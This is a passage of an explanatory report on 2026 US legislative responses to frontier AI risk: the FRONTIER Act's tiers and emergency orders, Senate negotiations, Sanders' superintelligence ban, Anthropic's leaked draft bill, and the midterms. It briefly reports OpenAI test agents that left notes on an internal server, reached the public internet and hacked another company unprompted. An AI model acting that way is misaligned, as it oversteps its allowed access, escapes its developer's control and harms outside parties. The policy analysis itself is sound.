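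The Senate got involved in September, the week Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made the news. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess the company's models. OpenAI replied to both by pointing to its own investigation and its published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley's inquiry was more serious for OpenAI because he belonged to the majority.

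### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It was still in committee in early September.

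The sponsors took the bill from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released on 4 June. The Hugging Face breach didn't inspire the bill, though OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the breach two days before the bill came out. One sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the breach as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

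The bill would put a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers of duties:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report on each new model they release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
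- **Large frontier developers** also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did.
- **Very large frontier developers** took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire a government-licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months.

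The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, which a company with a weak framework could pass every time. The licensed evaluator has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's own staff use. To get a license, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods work. It can lose the license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe.

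A model counts as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes easily. Many people would not accept that bet, and the evaluator would have a lot of discretion because nobody has a sound way to estimate the 1%.

### What the bill would have changed in July

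The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident using the state laws' four categories, but drops their requirement that someone be hurt when a developer loses control of a model. That removes the main doubt about whether OpenAI would have had to report the breach. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. If the 27 June alert counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 30 June, more than a week before the agents reached the public internet. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued in June that agents leaving notes on an internal server were still under its control.

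The report would have gone to the under secretary and to any state attorney general who had signed up to receive such reports. The under secretary could then have ordered a special assessment of OpenAI. Only the commerce secretary could have stopped the tests, through an emergency order, which works like this:

1. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
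2. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or skips this if there is no time, and issues a provisional order. It takes effect on delivery and can cover development and internal use as well as release.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
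4. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. Apart from constitutional claims, the developer can challenge the order in court only at this point.

Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison. But the secretary might not have been able to use these powers in July, because the bill sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the state laws: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A few agents on a message board in June would not have appeared to meet it.

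The bill also has two gaps in whom it covers. First, the under secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers will be able to match a 10<sup>26</sup> model with a tenth of the computing in a little over two years. Some dangerous models would then fall below the threshold and stay there unless Congress amended the law. Second, because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that sold nothing would avoid the framework, the audit and the licensed evaluator, however much it spent on building superintelligence.

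### What states would lose and gain

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois consist mostly of such obligations. The word "new" might exempt rules already in force, but the sponsors want a uniform national standard, so a court would probably read the ban more broadly.

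The ban has no end date. The June draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws, those on AI development, but only for three years. Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call that this provision had caused Trahan significant trouble.

Section 9 leaves states more room than the sponsors' talk of a single standard suggests. It preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably go ahead. It also preserves laws that protect children, such as Washington's on companion chatbots. Washington could probably still pass a law requiring developers to isolate their hacking tests and to stop when an alert goes off, because such a law wouldn't fall into any of the three areas.

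State attorneys general who signed up would also gain the power to sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, without having to show that anyone in their state had been harmed. If Brown signed up, he could sue OpenAI over a test in San Francisco. But, as under COPPA, a federal suit over the same violation would block his, or pause it if he had filed first. He also couldn't enforce the commerce secretary's emergency orders.

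### The Senate's draft and a ban on superintelligence

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a separate bill with two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Majority Leader John Thune, one of the letter's four recipients. They were close to proposing it at one point, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 10 September, people in Congress considered the bill the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

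The negotiators were debating a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking these precautions. According to Stan, the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care adapts to new technology better than a list of rules because the standard for reasonable precautions changes with the technology. It is also vaguer, so a company may not find out what the duty required until after an accident.

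The senators may not have agreed on which dangers to cover. Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description omits the July incident, in which agents hacked another company without anyone telling them to.

Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to go much further. In the second week of September he announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House. Representative Ro Khanna of California posted a plan that called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

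The Sanders proposal is the only one of these that clearly meets the coalition's request to prevent harmful superintelligence, and it goes further because it would ban all superintelligence. The coalition wanted other countries to slow down too, but the proposal would bind only companies within reach of American law.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main terms. Outside evaluators would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

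The draft's casualty and damage thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, and the danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. But evaluators would only have to register, not get a license. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the danger was imminent, and the draft would override some state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

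The court requirement matters most in an emergency. The secretary's order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect before the company can contest it, while under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until a judge agreed to stop it. Judges can issue emergency orders within days or even hours, but the government would need to have its evidence ready and explain it to a judge who may know little about AI.

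A decent argument for going to a judge first is that the commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure and could use an emergency power to punish a company the president disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude.

The requirement that the danger be imminent is harder to defend. Suppose a model can walk an amateur through making a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying. The danger is serious, but a judge could reasonably find that it isn't imminent. In June Anthropic had asked that governments be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That standard would cover this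 model. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent", but defines it as "present or impending", which gives the secretary more discretion.

Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. No federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, but a president might try to block a release under general emergency powers, and courts are less likely to allow that once Congress has set a specific procedure. The FRONTIER Act has the same drawback, because it makes the secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

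Anthropic said the draft turned the proposals it had been making since June into bill text. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company had argued that existing state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. After the leak, Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said Anthropic's draft bill left out some of what the company wanted, including Amodei's ideas on pacing AI, which it was still trying to put into policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would settle for. He has a point, because a legislator who reads a bill from the AI company best known for worrying about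 safety will tend to treat it as the most that safety requires, even if the company says it left things out.

### The letter's demands compared with the two bills

Neither proposal fully meets any of the five demands on the Illinois Attorney General's list.

| Demand | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts, with consistent benchmarks | **Partly met.** The Commerce Department licenses evaluators and sets minimum requirements, but each evaluator proposes its own benchmarks (sections 3 and 5). | **Partly met.** Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but need no license. |
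| Uniform, government-led incident response with public findings | **Partly met.** Developers report incidents within 72 hours, but the yearly report to Congress is anonymized (section 4). | **Partly met.** Evaluators report imminent dangers within 72 hours. |
| Safety decisions free of profit pressure | **Partly met.** The commerce secretary can halt a model in an emergency (section 8). Otherwise the developer decides. | **Partly met.** A court can halt a model in an emergency. Otherwise the developer decides. |
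| International cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence | **Absent.** Developers only have to explain how they use international best practices (section 4). | **Absent.** Anthropic hadn't yet turned its ideas on pacing into bill language. |
| No preemption, and full state authority to enforce federal rules | **Partly met.** Attorneys general can sue (sections 4 and 5), but the bill overrides state rules in three areas (section 9). | **Absent on preemption.** The draft overrides some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to change. |

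The FRONTIER Act comes closest to meeting the letter's demands on testing and state enforcement. It is weakest on international cooperation, the demand that matches Brown's warning about existential risk. The June discussion draft covered international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), but the sponsors left it out of the July bill. The bill also has no counterpart to the letter's sixth demand, for safeguards against anticompetitive behavior, although its lighter duties for smaller developers would help them compete.

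The bill's approach to incidents is much closer to a reporting system than to the public investigations the coalition wanted. Very large developers would have to publish redacted copies of their regular assessments, but the publication rule doesn't mention the special assessments the under secretary can order after an incident, the ones the public would most want to read.

### The White House and other opponents

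Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In March 2026, the White House advised Congress against creating a new federal body to make rules for AI. The June 2026 order made early government access to new models voluntary. In all three documents, the administration wanted Congress to restrain the states while placing few limits on the companies.

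The FRONTIER Act only partly fits this. It overrides state laws and works through an existing department, but it imposes binding duties, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump has said he supports "guardrails" but warned that too much regulation would make it harder for the United States to compete with China.

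The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it. The firm says that using a model to commit fraud is already illegal, and that rules on development burden everyone who builds models, including people who will never do any harm. This approach makes sense for fraud but not for the Hugging Face breach, where nobody was using the agents to attack the company.

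Others suspect the large companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His accusation is a harsher version of Stigler's argument, and it fits the FRONTIER Act poorly because the Act's most expensive duties apply to the largest developers.

OpenAI has shifted its position the most. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass a national safety law before it adjourned and to favor "meaningful action over policy perfection". The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could support audits and incident reports while opposing licenses.

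Some opponents of the June draft wanted stronger protection for the public. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a group of organizations told congressional leaders that Congress could pass the draft's worthwhile parts, such as transparency for the largest developers, on their own merits. If the sponsors dropped preemption, they would please these groups and the attorneys general but lose the part of the bill that the White House and the industry most wanted.

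### The midterms and the next Congress

None of the coalition's demands had become law by early December 2026. On 16 September, a week before the letter's date, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly.

The letter shouldn't get credit for the activity around it. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate negotiations, the inquiries and the Sanders proposal all came first, and Anthropic had been promoting the ideas in its draft since June. Two proposals followed in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. The senator, Maria Cantwell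 of Washington, was Brown's ally in the 2025 fight over the ten-year ban. But she had worked on AI for years, and the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced her.

The November elections changed the prospects for congressional action on AI more than anything else that autumn. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. House Democrats, who could only ask for Altman's and Amodei's testimony in August, will be able to compel it. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which would handle much of any AI bill in the Senate.

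It is less clear that voters asked for what the coalition wants. WilmerHale notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Congress could pass several AI laws in response to those concerns without addressing the testing of frontier models. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, which may make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

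Bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. The new Democratic majority could then drop or narrow section 9, as the attorneys general would like, but Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require Republican votes.
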